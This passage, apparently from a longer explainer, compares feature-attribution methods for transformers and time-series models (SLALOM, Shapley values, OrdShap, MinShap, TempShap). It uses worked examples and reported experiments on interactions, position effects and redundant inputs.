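$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

F is the log-odds for the sequence t. A word's value is the log-odds it would produce alone, and its importance determines its weight in the average when other words are present. Suppose "perfect" has a value of 3, "the" has a value of 1, and "perfect" gets four times the weight. Together they produce 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6. A sequence containing only "perfect" produces 3 however many times the word is repeated, as it would with attention.

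Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to one text by removing random words, running the transformer on what remains, and choosing the values and importances that best match its outputs. They then tested how well explanations predicted the change in output when they removed up to ten words. SLALOM's mean squared error was up to 70 percent lower than that of the next-best method, a version of LRP for transformers.

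SHAP did much better on a test that used only the ranking of the words. Its average score over three transformers was 0.032, matching the best version of SLALOM. So Shapley values can be a good guide to which words matter even when they are poor predictors of the effect of removing those words. With 5,000 samples, SHAP took 11.6 seconds per explanation and this version of SLALOM took 3.8.

SLALOM doesn't solve the problem of the two alarms, though. Its output for two inputs is a weighted average of their separate values, so it always lies between them. If a fever alone and a fast pulse alone both give log-odds of 0, SLALOM can't assign log-odds of 5 to the pair. Leemann and colleagues recommend it only for models with attention-like behaviour, and note that it doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

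### Is a summary enough?

In *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert, Lundberg and Lee, two of whom introduced SHAP, argue that an explanation has to be a summary because a model's output can depend on exponentially many subsets of inputs, too many for any user to read. On this view, a Shapley value is not defective because it leaves out an interaction, just as an average income is not defective because it leaves out inequality.

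Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, also treat attributions as summary statistics. A useful statistic answers a specific question, but they argue that attribution methods, which are all presented as showing which features are important, give such different results that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

A Shapley value of 0.5 means that adding the timestep raises the output by 0.5 on average over all orders in which the timesteps can be added, so the output may not fall by 0.5 if only that timestep is removed. To check for interactions among the five highest-ranked timesteps, a user can run the model with each one replaced and with each pair replaced. This takes only 16 runs per baseline, including one on the original sequence. Two timesteps interact if replacing both changes the output by more or less than the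 sum of the changes from replacing each alone.

### Values and positions

SLALOM's formula gives the same output for the same words in any order. Ordinary Shapley values depend on the order of the sequence, but they don't separate the effect of a reading's position from the effect of its value, as in the earlier example of the forecaster whose attention favoured the last reading.

Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, separate the two effects by rearranging the sequence before masking it. For each item i and position ℓ, they place the item at ℓ, put the other items in random orders, and compute the item's average contribution, $\gamma_{i,\ell}$. They then summarize each item in two ways. Its value importance is the average over all T positions,

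$$\bar\gamma_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\ell=1}^{T} \gamma_{i,\ell}$$

and its position importance is the slope of the straight line that best fits the contributions from the first position to the last.

In a simplified version of their example, a hat adds 3 to the output if it comes after a bag, and nothing otherwise. The sequence is hat, bag, so the output is 0. It stays at 0 if either or both items are removed, so both Shapley values are 0. If the order were bag, hat, the output would be 3 and each item would have a Shapley value of 1.5.

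| Item | Contribution in first place | Contribution in second place | Value importance | Position importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Bag | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | −1.5 |

Bordt and colleagues list treating a zero attribution as proof of irrelevance as a common mistake in using explanations. Someone who made that mistake here would miss that swapping the two items changes the output.

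Hill and colleagues tested position importance on transformers that predict death or a long stay from the sequence of tests, infusions and medications in intensive-care records. In 200 test sequences per task, they took the items with the largest position importance and moved those with positive scores towards the end and those with negative scores towards the beginning. If the scores were right, this should have raised the probability of the originally predicted class, and it generally did. Moving sentences made little difference to a model that judges film reviews, which suggests that its predictions hardly depend on sentence order.

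Moving items according to KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT and other existing attributions left the probability about the same on one hospital task and lowered it on the other tasks. This comparison isn't very fair, because those attributions were not designed to show which way to move an item. The contrast between the hospital records and the film reviews is better evidence that position importance measures something real.

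In one patient's record, KernelSHAP gave a bedside glucose test a high attribution, but OrdShap attributed that importance mainly to the test's position in the record. Hill and colleagues consider this plausible because the test is routine and provides little information about a patient's condition, while a test late in the record suggests a longer stay.

OrdShap has limitations too. If an item contributes 0 at the start of a sequence, 1 in the middle and 0 at the end, its position importance is zero, even though its position matters. The value importances also sum to the change in average output over all orders, rather than the change in the actual prediction. In the example they sum to 1.5, although the prediction is 0. OrdShap also shuffles the sequence, which for hourly heart rates creates the same kind of sudden jumps as mixing data from different patients.

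Hill and colleagues prove that value importance is an ordinary Shapley value, computed for the model's average output over different orders. The Shapley formula can therefore account for order if the user includes order in the calculation. DeepSHAP replaces only values and leaves each reading at its actual time, so its attributions can show that replacing a reading affects the prediction, but not that the reading's timing is the reason. Moving the reading to another hour and running the model again is a simple first check.

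### Timesteps that duplicate each other

Two timesteps can share credit even though the model needs only one of them. In the earlier example, the alarm sounds when either reading is high. When both are high, each gets 0.5, but the alarm would still sound if either one alone were replaced.

*MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which this sharing misleads someone choosing which data to collect. In a chain of three readings, the second is the first plus noise, the third is the second plus noise, and the outcome is the third plus noise. Once the third reading is known, the first adds no information about the outcome. But if the third is unknown, the first can help predict the outcome, so its Shapley value is positive. The Shapley values of the three readings are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6 when measured by how much of the outcome's variance they explain.

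As with conditional Shapley values, this credit reflects the information in the data, not what a particular model uses.

The usual alternative is to remove one input at a time. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that such scores measure an input's unique contribution, which can be near zero if others carry the same information. TempShap, the method by Zhao and colleagues, is an attempt to show that Shapley values handle this case better. It explains the error of a forecast instead of the forecast itself:

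$$v(S) = -(Y - \hat Y_S)^2$$

Y is the actual outcome and $\hat Y_S$ is the forecast when only the cells in S keep their real values and the rest are set to their training averages. A positive attribution means a cell made the forecast more accurate. The calculation needs Y, so it can only be done after the outcome is known.

Zhao and colleagues first checked that the method finds signals in the right place. They generated sequences of 24 timesteps and eight features in which one feature mattered only at timesteps 8 to 11 and another only at 16 to 19. These two features ranked highest, and the average positions of their attributions were 9.7 and 17.0, close to the true centres of 9.5 and 17.5.

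Their test with two noisy copies of one signal also compared cell-level Shapley values with removing one cell at a time. Suppose a forecaster averages the two copies, both copies and the true outcome are 2, and the baseline is 0. The squared error is 4 with neither copy, 1 with one and 0 with both. The first copy added reduces the error by 3 and the second by 1. Each copy's Shapley value is the average over both orders, 2, so the two values add up to the full reduction of 4. Removing either copy alone raises the error by only 1, so the two removal scores add up to 2, half of that reduction.

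The experiment matched this almost exactly. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, Shapley values assigned the pair 104 percent of its joint value, and removing one cell at a time assigned it 50 percent. When the correlation was 0.20, the figures were 72 and 84 percent, but they varied too much for the difference to mean much.

This advantage doesn't automatically carry over to DeepSHAP, which explains predictions. In the example, the forecast rises from 0 to 1 to 2 as the copies are added, so both methods give each copy exactly 1. The gap between the methods comes from squaring the error. For predictions, a similar gap appears only if the copies act as substitutes in the network, as they do in the alarm.

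### Deletion under redundancy

Zhao and colleagues also tested the rankings on real weather, electricity-transformer and exchange-rate data, using three kinds of model and three random seeds on each dataset, for 27 runs in total. They ranked the cells using 24 sequences and deleted them in that order from 24 others. The table shows how often TempShap's rankings did better than those from removing one cell at a time and those from PAX-TS, which measures how the forecast reacts to local changes in the input.

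| Comparison | Deleted cells set to the average | Deleted cells filled in from the remaining data |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Shapley values against removing one cell | 26 of 27 | 11 of 27 |
| Signed Shapley values against PAX-TS | 24 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Absolute Shapley values against removing one cell | 16 of 27 | 21 of 27 |

In the first column, signed Shapley values win almost every time. But that test replaces cells with the same averages that TempShap used as its baseline, and the advantage disappears when the replacement values are estimated from the cells that remain. These estimates were unreliable for some deletions in the electricity-transformer data, but even without that dataset, signed Shapley values beat removing one cell in only 5 of 18 runs. Zhao and colleagues say the reason the result depends on the replacement values is still an open problem.

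TempShap's signed ranking deletes the helpful cells first and leaves the harmful ones, which can make the forecast worse than masking every cell would. DeepSHAP can't reproduce this ranking because its signs show whether a cell raised or lowered the forecast, not whether it made the forecast more accurate.

Defenders of Shapley values see the sharing of credit as a strength. *Explaining by Removing* argues that Shapley values account for redundancy, while removing one input at a time neglects complex interactions. The alarm example supports this view, since removing one input at a time gives both inputs a score of zero.

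The more serious risk is that many near-duplicates each look unimportant. If any one of 12 nearly identical hourly readings is enough to raise a risk score by 0.6, each gets an attribution of only 0.05, so a reader can't conclude from one low attribution that the model ignores that period. Adding up the attributions of near-duplicates, as suggested earlier, gives 0.6, and replacing all 12 readings together would confirm it.
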